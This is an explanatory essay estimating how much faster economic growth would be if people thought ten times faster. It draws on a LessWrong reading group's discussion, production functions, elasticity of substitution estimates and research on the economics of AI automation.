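# How Much Faster Would an Economy Grow if People Thought Ten Times Faster?

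## The question and the economics needed to answer it

In October 2014, Katja Grace asked an online reading group: "If people were ten times faster, how much faster would economic growth be?" She hosted the group on the discussion forum LessWrong. It was reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about minds far more capable than human ones, and had reached the chapter on the forms such minds could take. The question here is what would happen if everyone thought ten times faster while machines, crops, ships and chemical reactions kept their present pace.

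The fullest answer came from a member called solipsist, who reversed the question so that people stay as they are and the laws of physics run ten times slower. Multiplying everything by ten then gives the original case. In the slow-physics world, factories and farms fall behind, while services, which make up most of output, lose much less. The kinds of work that people do relatively well change quickly, which creates easy gains, for instance from making goods with more workers and fewer machines. Growth rises while industries make these gains, then slows.

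Liso, another member, was less hopeful and guessed that growth would probably not be much faster, because a farmer who thinks ten times faster still gets one summer a year. SteveG went through the occupations and wrote that drivers would gain little unless they could do something else while driving. For people who carry or handle things, SteveG thought the gain would depend on whether their hands sped up too. If only their thoughts did, farmers could plan the harvest far better but would still need a lot of people to pick it. SteveG saw large gains among people who master several professions and managers who supervise fifty staff instead of five, but also expected some people to spend the extra time on video games and soap operas.

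Nobody in the exchange gave a number. The answers conflict less than they seem to, because solipsist was describing a whole economy as it adjusts and Liso was describing a single industry that cannot adjust. Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how much of the economy resembles the farm and how well the rest can manage without that part.

In a *cognition speed-up*, every person does the same thinking as before, equally well, in a tenth of the time. Each person then experiences ten hours of *subjective time* in one hour of *calendar time*, the time on the clock. Growth rates are always per calendar year.

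### Speed superintelligence and the economics of AI

Bostrom calls a mind of this kind a *speed superintelligence*. In the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo defines it as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but much greater speed. Bostrom contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

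Making people ten times faster is also different from having ten times as many people. In notes for the session, Grace gave the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Ten times as many people would also need ten times as much food and housing.

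Economists have considered a similar question about AI, which adds large amounts of fast thinking to an economy without making crops grow or furnaces run any faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at a Stanford business school reunion, Jones (2026) described a scenario with billions of virtual research assistants that run 100 times faster than people. In the paper of the same title, he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but he expects the acceleration to come slowly because people will still have to do the tasks that machines cannot. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of all economic inputs.

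The same objection came up in the reading group within a week of Grace's question. The notes for the next session, *Superintelligence 6*, mention the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster human thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes soon hold it back. Economists have not settled the matter since. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. A thought experiment that fixes the speed of thought at ten times today's isolates the disagreement about economic effects.

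Results about AI only partly apply here, because firms can copy an AI system, improve it every year and connect it to robots. The speed-up in thinking happens once, to a fixed number of people, and does not change their machines.

### Output, inputs and the production function

A bakery is enough to illustrate the basic tools.

*Output* is the quantity of goods and services that a business or a country produces. The bakery's output is its bread. To avoid counting the flour twice, once at the mill and again in the loaf, statisticians take each business's output and subtract what it buys from other businesses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, calls the remainder *value added*. Adding up value added across all industries gives gross domestic product, or GDP. The *growth rate* is the percentage by which output rises in a year.

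*Labour* is the work that people do, and *capital* is the machines, buildings, vehicles and other produced equipment they do it with. In the bakery, labour is the bakers' hours, and capital is the ovens, mixers and delivery van. A firm buys a piece of capital once and uses it for years, but it wears out, so part of each year's investment only replaces what the firm has lost. Economists call this loss *depreciation*. The Bureau's measure of capital is broader and includes land, which people can't produce more of by thinking faster.

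A *production function* is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The Bureau bases its productivity measures on a version by the economist Robert Solow:

Y = A × f(K, L)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the state of technology. For the bakery, the function gives the number of loaves that a given number of ovens and bakers can produce. If the owner doubles both, she can expect twice the bread. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If she doubles only the bakers, she gets less than twice the bread, because they must share the ovens.

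*Factor shares* are the fractions of income that go to each input. After the bakery pays for flour and electricity, the rest of its income goes to the staff and to whoever owns the ovens. The *labour share* is the fraction of this remainder that goes to the staff, and the *capital share* is the fraction that goes to the owners. A bakery that decorates wedding cakes by hand is *labour-intensive*, since wages make up most of its costs, while a plant that bakes sliced bread on an automatic line is *capital-intensive*.

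If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, the labour share also measures how strongly output responds to labour. With a share of 0.6, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. This is why the shares appear in almost every estimate of growth. The rule holds for small changes, but the shares may shift during a tenfold change, so applying today's labour share to the whole change requires an assumption about how well labour can replace capital.

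*Total factor productivity* is output relative to all inputs taken together, and corresponds to A in the formula. It rises when the bakery reorganises its night shift and gets more bread from the same bakers and ovens. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it as what is left over:

growth of A = growth of Y − (capital share × growth of K) − (labour share × growth of L)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) that output in US private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. Capital and labour combined grew by 1.7%, so total factor productivity grew by 0.8% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

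A cognition speed-up could enter this formula through either labour or A. The Bureau counts hours by the clock and adjusts them for traits such as age and education, so it would record no additional labour and an enormous rise in A. An economist who counted subjective hours would instead record up to ten times as much labour and no change in A. Either method works, but using both would count the same speed-up twice.

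### Substitution and weak links

How much ten times more thinking can raise output depends above all on how well thinking can substitute for other inputs. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another and a firm keeps its output the same, σ is the percentage by which the firm increases its use of the cheaper input relative to the other. In a bakery, σ is high between bakers and mixers because either can knead dough, but close to 0 between bakers and ovens because no number of bakers can replace an oven.

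Economists often write the production function in a form that makes σ explicit, known as the constant-elasticity or CES function:

Y = A × [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number a sets the weight of capital. In units where Y, K, L and A all equal 1 before the change, a is the initial capital share. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), in which factor shares are constant.

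The value 1 also matters when the ovens stay fixed and labour grows without end. If σ is 1 or above, output grows without end too, though each further unit of labour may add less. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by the ovens.

Tasks that combine in this second way are *weak links*. Production needs all of them, and the slowest limits the whole process. In the bakery, dough has to rise before anyone can bake it. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who took it partly from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which happened because rubber sealing rings had turned brittle in the cold. Jones points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, since a person still has to decide what to compute.

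There is no single value of σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a value below 1 between tasks and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. They also point out that these two elasticities differ once firms can reassign tasks from people to machines. An economy may therefore be rigid in the first month after a speed-up but much more flexible ten years later.

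The evidence for research is even more divided. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate σ between thinking and computing power in AI research. In the baseline model, the two inputs replace each other easily. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of the experiments that researchers at the frontier need, and its estimate of σ is close to 0. Because these results differ so widely, a careful estimate of the speed-up has to try several values of σ and show how the answer changes.

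### Comparative advantage

A person has a *comparative advantage* in the work where their lead over others is largest, or their lag smallest, in proportional terms. Say the owner of the bakery is faster than her assistant at both decorating cakes and packing boxes. If the ratio of her speed to his is higher in decorating, the bakery does best when she decorates and he packs, even though he is the slower packer.

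The same logic determines which tasks go to machines and which go to workers. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine produces more per dollar of rent than a worker does per dollar of pay. A cognition speed-up changes this comparison for every task at once, by a lot for bookkeeping and hardly at all for driving a van. Solipsist's easy gains come from acting on these changes.

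In some models of automation, including Jones and Tonetti's, a task never returns to people once a machine has taken it over. This is a sensible simplification for decades in which machines improve faster than workers do. But if people thought ten times faster, some firms might find it cheaper to give tasks back to workers, so Jones and Tonetti's model would need changing before anyone could use it to answer this question.

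### Level effects and growth effects

Grace asked about growth, but many replies are about the amount of output. A *level effect* is a lasting rise in the amount an economy produces. A *growth effect* is a lasting rise in the yearly rate at which that amount increases. When the bakery buys a second oven, it bakes more bread from then on, but its output doesn't keep rising. If the bakers instead began finding better methods twice as fast, and kept this up, the gap between their output and what it would otherwise have been would widen every year.

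A level effect is easy to confuse with a growth effect because it takes time to arrive and looks like faster growth while it does. Saving is the standard textbook case. According to a summary from the publisher Macmillan, a higher saving rate brings a period of rapid growth, which slows as the economy approaches its new steady state. Solipsist's forecast follows the same pattern of rapid growth and then a slowdown.

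American history gives some reason to expect level effects. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer permanently raised that rate. Jones cautions that these inventions may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. The steady rate is therefore weak evidence that a very large change in research would leave the growth rate unchanged.

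### The example economy

An invented economy with round numbers makes it possible to follow each effect separately.

| Feature of the example economy | Value |
|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 0.6 |
| Capital share of income | 0.4 |
| Population growth | 1% a year |
| Growth of output per person | 2% a year |
| Depreciation of capital | 5% a year |

Total output therefore grows by about 3% a year before anything speeds up. These figures are close to those of a rich country. The simulations Jones presented start from growth of 2.0% per person and a capital share of 38.2%. Depreciation of 5% is a rough average over buildings, which last for decades, and computers, which have shorter lives.

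In an economy like this one, the 2% growth per person ultimately comes from better technology. Adding more machines per worker cannot sustain that growth alone, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before and all of them wear out. The table doesn't give the value of σ or the mix of industries. Both matter a great deal, so an estimate has to state its assumptions about them.

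### The order of the steps

An estimate goes through seven steps. Each one relaxes something that the earlier ones held fixed, which keeps the same gain from entering twice.

1. Decide which activities speed up, and restate the change as slower physics. This yields a list of the work that gets done faster per calendar hour and the work that does not.
2. Estimate the *first jump*, the rise in output before anyone adds equipment and before research has had time to matter. The factor shares and σ do most of the work here. Solipsist's claim that wages fall in the slow-physics world also belongs to this step.
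3. Find the industries that must wait for physical processes. An average over the whole economy hides Liso's farmer, and this step corrects the first jump for such cases.
4. Move workers between industries and change production methods to suit fast labour. The additional output is the *reallocation gain*, and its source is comparative advantage.
5. Add machines. Fast workers make further equipment more valuable, so firms invest, and output climbs over a period of years towards a higher level.
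6. Add faster research. This requires an *idea production function*, a formula that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate at which technology improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses one that separates thinking from the physical inputs to research, such as laboratory equipment. A lasting growth effect, if there is one, has to come from here.
7. Work out when growth slows. The earlier steps give the size of each gain, and this one gives its timing, including the conditions under which growth would stay high.

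## Deciding what is sped up and restating it as slower physics

SteveG doubted whether people's hands would speed up along with their thoughts. That question has to be settled first because it determines how much of a day's work would take less time. The phrase "thinking ten times faster" leaves several such questions open, and the answers to some of them change the result a great deal.

### What speeds up, and for whom

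The narrowest version speeds up thinking and leaves nerves, senses and muscles as they are. A wider version would speed up the whole body, so that people's movements kept up with their thoughts, but it would break the rule that physical processes keep their present pace. Moving an arm the same distance in a tenth of the time takes a hundred times the acceleration, and so a hundred times the force.

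Faster senses would also cause problems. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) examines what happens when computers get much faster than their surroundings. The world looks dim to a fast sensor because less light arrives in each interval. An eye that took ten times as many pictures a second would have a tenth of the light for each. The world also seems slow to respond, because commands and responses take time to travel. Nerve signals cover very roughly 50 metres a second, so a round trip between the brain and a hand one metre away takes 0.04 seconds. A sped-up person would experience that as 0.4 seconds, not counting the time the muscles take to move.

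The estimate therefore speeds up thinking only. Consider a driver at 100 km/h who takes one second to react: 0.6 seconds to decide and 0.4 seconds for the nerve signals to travel and the foot to move. Thinking ten times faster cuts the decision to 0.06 seconds and the whole reaction to 0.46 seconds, so the car travels 13 metres before the brakes come on instead of 28. The distance it needs to stop after that is unchanged.

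The speedup could apply to everyone or to only some people. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers the second case, using a room from a Japanese cartoon in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Most of the valuable uses it finds are races. A hedge fund could send in its analysts for a year of research and beat its competitors to the result. Sandberg likewise mentions financial markets in which the fastest trader takes the whole prize. Much of the profit from winning such races is money that others lose, so it is a poor measure of any gain in output. If everyone sped up, nobody would have a head start, and the amount of thinking done per calendar hour would rise tenfold, compared with only 1.9-fold if one person in ten sped up.

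Lifespans could stay fixed in calendar years or in subjective years. People in the cartoon's chamber age a full year during their day inside, and the essay gives this as a main reason the room would be so little use. They gain no extra life and only live part of it earlier. It would be a disaster if everybody aged at the speed of thought. An 80-year life would end after eight calendar years, before a child's body had finished growing, and a pregnancy would take up seven and a half of its subjective years. Ageing is a bodily process, like digestion, so it is more consistent to leave lifespans unchanged in calendar years. A career of 40 calendar years then contains 400 subjective years.

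Learning speeds up wherever it consists of thinking. A four-year degree consisting only of reading and problem-solving would take less than five months, if the student could turn the pages fast enough. Practice on a lathe or a patient would take nearly as long as before, and so would the physical growth of a child's brain. SteveG imagined some people holding several professional degrees before their tenth birthday, which would require childhood to speed up as well. The gains from extra study do not belong in the first jump, because people would know no more on the first morning than they did the night before.

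To keep the speed-up at ten, the estimate has to assume that people stay awake for the same share of the day as they do now. Solipsist thought that sleep would no longer follow the sun, and suggested eight cycles of 30 subjective hours in each turn of the Earth. Alternatively, people might still sleep at night and stay awake for 160 subjective hours at a stretch. Either way they are awake for about two thirds of the time, or some 160 subjective hours per calendar day. Liso raised the possibility that people would also burn out ten times faster. If tiredness depends on how much people have thought, but recovery is bodily and still takes eight calendar hours, they would need eight hours of sleep after every 1.6 calendar hours awake (16 subjective hours). They would then be awake for four calendar hours a day, or 40 subjective hours, which is only two and a half times what they have now.

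The scenario also assumes that thinking faster takes no extra energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If its power use rose in proportion to its speed, it would need 200 watts, and people would have to eat almost three times as much.

### Changing the unit of time

Write t for calendar time and s for subjective time, both in years, so that s = 10t. If Y is output, then

(1/Y) × dY/dt = 10 × (1/Y) × dY/ds

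The left side is the growth rate per calendar year, and the right side is ten times the growth rate per subjective year. Y can count loaves per calendar day or per subjective day, because the factor of ten cancels. The equation only converts units, so it holds no matter what has sped up.

Suppose first that everything sped up tenfold, including ovens, wheat, ships and the sun. Sandberg points out that this would be no change, because people notice time mostly by how things change relative to one another. The example economy would still grow by 3% per subjective year. A calendar year would contain ten subjective years, so the economy would grow by 1.03^10 − 1, or about 34%, per calendar year. (The factor is exactly ten for continuously compounded rates, which rise from 2.96% to 29.6%.) An outside observer would see extraordinary growth, but the events would be the same and only their dates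 would differ.

In the actual question, the ovens and the wheat do not speed up. Measured in subjective time, physics is ten times slower, so growth per subjective year will probably fall below 3%. The equation turns the original question into a more manageable one about how far that growth falls.

| Growth per subjective year | Growth per calendar year |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% (no faster than before) |
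| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 3% | 34% (as if everything had sped up) |

The last row is the case in which slow machines and crops don't reduce growth at all. Growth could still be higher than this row shows for a while as industries adapt.

Some other figures in the example economy need converting. Population still grows by 1% per calendar year, because pregnancy and growing up take as long as before, so it grows by 0.1% per subjective year. Depreciation falls from 5% to about 0.5% per subjective year, at least for equipment that rusts or weathers at its old pace. Pay and interest are amounts per unit of time, so they need the same conversion. The number of ovens and the labour share, which is a ratio, need no conversion. It is unclear whether people's impatience depends on calendar or subjective time, and this affects how much they invest.

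The most common mistake is mixing the two clocks. Someone who works in subjective years but leaves depreciation at 5% will have equipment losing 40% of its value each calendar year, so an oven that used to last 20 years lasts only two. Someone else might count ten times as many hours of thought, find the resulting output per calendar year, and then multiply by ten again because solipsist said to multiply everything by ten. Testing the calculation with a uniform tenfold speed-up catches both errors, because output per calendar year should then be exactly ten times higher. If it is 100 times higher, someone has converted twice, and if it is unchanged, someone has forgotten to convert.

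### How the same change looks from other speeds

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry about nearly the reverse situation, in which AI makes technology advance ten times faster while people think at their usual pace. For comparison, they ask the reader to imagine that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 took the full century, but that everyone was awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. If people instead thought ten times faster, that 16-hour-40-minute day would feel almost a week long.

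MacAskill and Moorhouse also compress the century's events into a decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If thinking alone had sped up, the 13 days of the real crisis would have felt like 130 to Kennedy, while the Soviet ships crossed the Atlantic at their ordinary speed. They expect worse decisions when technology speeds up and human thinking does not. Their argument suggests that decisions would improve in the opposite case, though it gives no estimate of how much, or of the effect on growth.

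Their paper also mentions a kind of delay that a list of physical processes would miss. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 calendar days ahead, which would feel like at least 150 days to sped-up officials. A rule imposes that wait, not physics, so people who found it unbearable could change it. Such delays belong with the things that adapt, though they may hold up the economy at first.

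Clock speeds can differ by far more than a factor of ten. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) discusses emulations, hypothetical copies of human brains running on computers. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. Slowing one down therefore saves money, though it saves little more once memory is the main cost. From rough figures for the brain, the economist Robin Hanson put the slowest emulations at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

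At the middle estimate, a thousand years of history would pass in about three subjective seconds. An economy growing at an ordinary 3% a year would become more than ten thousand times larger in each of those seconds.

Growth would seem slow to fast minds. Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double about once a month, and a typical emulation to think around a thousand times faster than a person. For that emulation, one doubling would take 83 subjective years, which is growth of less than 1% a year. People who thought ten times faster would notice a smaller version of this effect. If the economy kept growing at 3% per calendar year, it would double every 23 years, which would feel like 234 years to them, and they might well call it stagnant. Their complaints about slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that the speed-up had failed.

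### Checking the slow-physics picture

Solipsist's description of a world with slower physics is useful because it turns an unfamiliar change into a list of ordinary ones, but a few of the entries are wrong.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| A day lasts 240 hours | Correct |
| Sunlight is ten times weaker | Correct per subjective hour |
| Muscles and engines are ten times weaker | Correct for the work they do per subjective hour, but they can lift the same loads |
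| Things weigh a tenth as much | Wrong: the factor is a hundred |
| Cars travel at 10 km/h and handle as they do at 100 | Correct |
| Each extra kilometre of shipping costs ten times as much | Too high, because the ship burns no more fuel |
| Renewable energy is a tenth as appealing | Does not follow |
| Phone calls take up ten times as much network capacity | True only if people also talk ten times faster |

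The error about weight comes from treating an acceleration like a speed. A subjective second is a tenth of an ordinary one, so a speed, which is measured per second, falls to a tenth in subjective units, while an acceleration, which is measured per second per second, falls to a hundredth. Gravity therefore drops from 9.8 metres per second per second to 0.098. A cup falling from a table one metre high takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, which a sped-up person experiences as 4.5 seconds. If gravity were only ten times weaker, the fall would seem to last 1.4 seconds.

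A suitcase would be no easier to lift, because muscle force, measured in the same units, also falls to a hundredth. But people would notice its inertia. Swinging it at what feels like a normal pace would take a hundred times the usual force, so solipsist was right that inertia becomes important. Viscosity does not, since water would pour in exactly the same pattern, just more slowly.

Energy is easiest to count in something physical, such as litres of fuel. A wheat field receives the same sunlight per calendar hour as before, so it receives a tenth as much per subjective hour. An engineer who redefined the watt in subjective seconds would get a thousandth instead, because the joule is also defined using seconds. Both figures are correct in their own units, but only the first helps us work out how much bread the field will yield.

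The claim about renewable energy leaves out that other power stations slow down too. A coal plant's boiler and turbine also deliver a tenth as much energy per subjective hour. A solar panel that lasts 25 calendar years still generates the same electricity over its life, so its disadvantage is much smaller than tenfold and depends mostly on how patient its owner is. Similarly, shipping ties up the crew and vessel for ten times as many subjective hours per kilometre, but the fuel bill is unchanged.

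Solipsist thought that email and other telecommunication would be almost unaffected. That is reasonable for email, but long-distance conversation would be harder, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, which Sandberg treats as close to the limit. If someone 20,000 kilometres away answered a question at once, the reply would still take nearly two subjective seconds to arrive, and no invention could shorten the wait by much.

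Speech is a larger problem. People speak at around 150 words a minute, which becomes 15 words per subjective minute if only their thoughts speed up. Solipsist wrote that people would type more slowly, but the remark about phone calls assumes that speech keeps up with thought. SteveG made a similar mistake, keeping the speed of walking and carrying unchanged but predicting that queues at shop checkouts would vanish and that people would communicate ten times faster.

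It is easy to speed up muscles by accident, because everyday words such as "serve", "teach" and "write" cover both thinking and movement. Timing a single job reveals the mistake. If a cashier needs three minutes per customer and spends half a minute of that thinking, a cashier who thinks ten times faster needs 2 minutes 33 seconds, which is 15% less. Such mistakes matter for the whole estimate, because services make up most of output and much service work consists of talking, which also uses muscles.

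### Speed, number and quality

In Grace's example of looking up a fact online, the advantage of one fast person over ten ordinary ones depends on how much individual searches vary. Suppose an ordinary person takes between 8 and 12 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely. The quickest of ten ordinary people then needs 8.4 minutes on average, while one person working ten times faster needs one minute. If an ordinary search instead takes between 0 and 20 minutes, the quickest of the ten finishes in 1.8 minutes on average, so ten ordinary people do almost as well as one fast person.

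Having more people also works well when they can divide up the work. Sandberg's example is adding a long list of numbers. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to add 1,024 numbers. With enough processors to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, the job takes ten rounds. Extra processors don't help with calculations in which each step needs the previous result, such as the paths of three bodies pulling on one another. Greater speed shortens both kinds of work. It also avoids the effort of keeping many people informed about one another's progress, which is a particular burden in research.

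Better thinking is harder to compare because it has no natural unit, and Grace noted that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a given factor. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano said that a gradual gain in speed shortens every task gradually, whereas a gradual gain in quality can suddenly bring a task within reach. The cognition speed-up excludes gains in quality by definition. A person who could not follow a proof in ten subjective years still can't follow it when those years fit into one calendar year. But people could try problems that used to take longer than a lifetime, so some of the results might look from outside like the work of better minds.

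Unlike people who think ten times faster, ten times as many people would have ten times as many hands, so they could pick the harvest that SteveG's farmers had planned. In the production function, L represents workers' physical labor as well as their thought. Multiplying L by ten therefore describes a workforce ten times larger, and it describes a cognition speed-up only for work that consists entirely of thought.

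## Estimating the first jump in output, before any machines are added

If a bakery's staff start thinking ten times faster but have the same ovens and van, the first jump in output is the extra bread they can make that day. For a whole economy, the jump can be estimated from just the share of income that goes to the work that speeds up and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists disagree about both, so the estimate can be anything from a few per cent to a fourfold rise.

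### The formula

The starting point is the CES production function, again in units where everything equals 1 before the change, so that income shares serve as the weights. Call the share of the sped-up input s, which leaves 1−s for everything else. The speed-up makes the input ten times as effective, so its quantity goes from 1 to 10 while everything else stays at 1. This gives

new output ÷ old output = [(1−s) + s × 10^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

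When σ is exactly 1, the exponent on the right has a denominator of zero. But as σ approaches 1, the result approaches 10^s, the same value the Cobb–Douglas function gives.

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ [(1−s) + s/10]

Computer engineers know this expression as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a program spends 60 minutes calculating and 40 minutes waiting for data from a disk. A processor that is ten times faster cuts the 60 minutes to 6, so a run takes 46 minutes instead of 100, and the computer completes 2.17 times as many runs a day. Even an infinitely fast processor would leave the 40 minutes of waiting, which limits the gain to a factor of 2.5.

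The match with Amdahl's law makes mental arithmetic easier, but it isn't evidence that σ is 0.5. A computer that calculates faster can start its next run sooner and so use part of the saved time on its slow disk, but a bakery can't turn saved thinking time into ovens. Amdahl's law does apply directly to one person's working day. If a cashier who spends half a minute of every three thinking starts to think ten times faster, she can use the saved time to scan more shopping and serve about 18% more customers.

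### The first jump in the example economy

Labour earns 0.6 of all income in the example economy. This example assumes for now that all of this is pay for thinking, and that σ = 0.3. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −2.33, and 10^−2.33 is 0.0046, so labour's term in the brackets shrinks from 0.6 to 0.0028. Adding the 0.4 for capital gives 0.4028. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1), which is −0.43, gives 1.48, so output rises by 48%.

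The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, and for a case in which only desk-based thinking speeds up.

| σ | All labour speeds up (s = 0.6) | Only desk-based thinking speeds up (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 times | 2.15 times |
| 0.75 | 3.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Total output in this economy normally grows by 3% a year, so a first jump to 2.17 times its starting level equals about 26 years of ordinary growth, and a jump to 1.19 times equals about six years. Both jumps raise the level of output once, without changing its long-run growth rate.

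The figure of one third comes from Jones and Tonetti, who take pay to be about two thirds of GDP and assume that half of it is for tasks a person could do remotely on a computer. In the example economy, where pay is a slightly smaller share of income, a third of all income is 56% of pay.

The left-hand column overstates the gain because it treats all pay as pay for thinking, including pay for physical work such as moving furniture, which faster thinking would not speed up tenfold. The mistake is easy to make because the labour share is reported as a single number. At σ = 0.5, it raises the estimated gain from 43% to 117%.

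How thinking is spread across jobs also matters. Suppose half of all pay is for thinking. In one economy, half the workers only think and the rest only move things, so s is 0.3. In another, every worker spends half of each task thinking and half moving things. By Amdahl's law, each worker then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. This factor replaces the 10 in the formula, and s is 0.6 again.

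| σ | Thinking and moving in separate jobs | Both in every job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

When σ is low, the gain is larger if jobs combine thinking and physical work. A nurse who decides on a treatment faster can spend more time giving it, while an accountant who finishes early can't help on the ward without changing jobs. When σ is high, extra thinking is useful even if physical work doesn't speed up, so the gain is larger if some people only think. Most real jobs are mixed, so the right-hand column of the earlier table may somewhat understate the gain when σ is low.

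### Why infinite speed would add little more

A natural reply to these modest numbers is that people might think a hundred times faster, or a million. Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case for AI by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some fixed set of tasks. When σ is below 1, the term for those tasks disappears from the brackets as their productivity grows, which leaves

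new output ÷ old output = [1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

If a set of tasks makes up a small share s of GDP, infinite productivity at those tasks raises output by about s × σ/(1−σ), which is about s when σ = 0.5. Software makes up around 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If cognitive tasks make up a third of GDP, infinite productivity at all of them would raise output by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3.

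The same formula applies to people who think faster, because it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine does the thinking. A tenfold speed-up captures most of the possible gain unless σ is fairly high.

| σ (with s = 1/3) | Ten times faster | Infinitely fast | Part of the possible gain captured at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 3.38 | 34% |

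At σ = 0.3, doubling the speed of thought would raise output by 14%, three quarters of the gain from infinite speed. The exact speedup, ten in Grace's question, therefore matters much less for the first jump than σ does. These results hold only while the division of tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate decades in which machines take over more and more tasks, and growth accelerates in those simulations.

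### Choosing a value for σ

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb–Douglas function look like a fair simplification. They argue that this average is much too high because researchers prefer to publish positive, statistically significant estimates. When the data are noisy, only a large estimate is significant, so imprecise studies tend to report large values.

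Correcting for this publication bias lowers the average to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also give more weight to studies with better methods, it falls to 0.3, with a 95% upper limit of 0.6. To get this result, it is enough to favor estimates that compare industries instead of countries and that use evidence on how firms respond to the cost of capital instead of relying on wages alone. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, and economists cite different numbers from their work. Jones and Tonetti cite 0.3, while Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, cites 0.5. Young's own estimate, from 61 US private industries between 1987 and 2021, is also around 0.5.

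The dispute has lasted because the same facts fit many values of σ. If firms use more machines per worker after wages rise, they may be replacing expensive workers, or a new technology may have made workers less useful at any wage. In 1978, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that economists cannot tell these explanations apart using just data on output, inputs and their prices over time. Every estimate therefore needs an extra assumption about technology or a source of wage differences unrelated to technology.

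Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, took the second approach, comparing US factories in places with different wages. Some of the wage differences come from causes such as a pleasant climate, which attracts workers but should not affect how a factory is run. Within a single plant, they found values of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The range for manufacturing as a whole was higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because higher wages also shift sales towards plants that rely more on machines. The first jump excludes this kind of reallocation, so the lower range is the relevant one here.

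Some economists believe that σ is above 1. Oberfield and Raval mention an estimate of 1.25 by Karabarbounis and Neiman, based on differences in capital prices between countries, and one of 1.3 to 1.6 by Thomas Piketty. Both estimates come from work that explains the fall in labour's share of income by an increase in capital, an explanation that works only if σ is above 1. Young describes another puzzle that a high σ would solve. If σ were below 1.38, US figures would imply that either capital or labour became less productive between 1987 and 2021. He still thinks a low σ is more likely, because he would expect the measured productivity of capital to fall if firms spread their machines over more tasks. At σ = 1.25 and s = 0.6, output would first jump to 4.5 times its earlier level.

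The type of equipment may explain part of the disagreement. Using data from European countries, Jerbashian found in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* that computing equipment and intellectual property together readily replace labour, while traditional capital such as machinery and buildings does not. This suggests that a shortage of traditional capital, such as ovens, would limit the gains from faster thinking more than a shortage of computers would.

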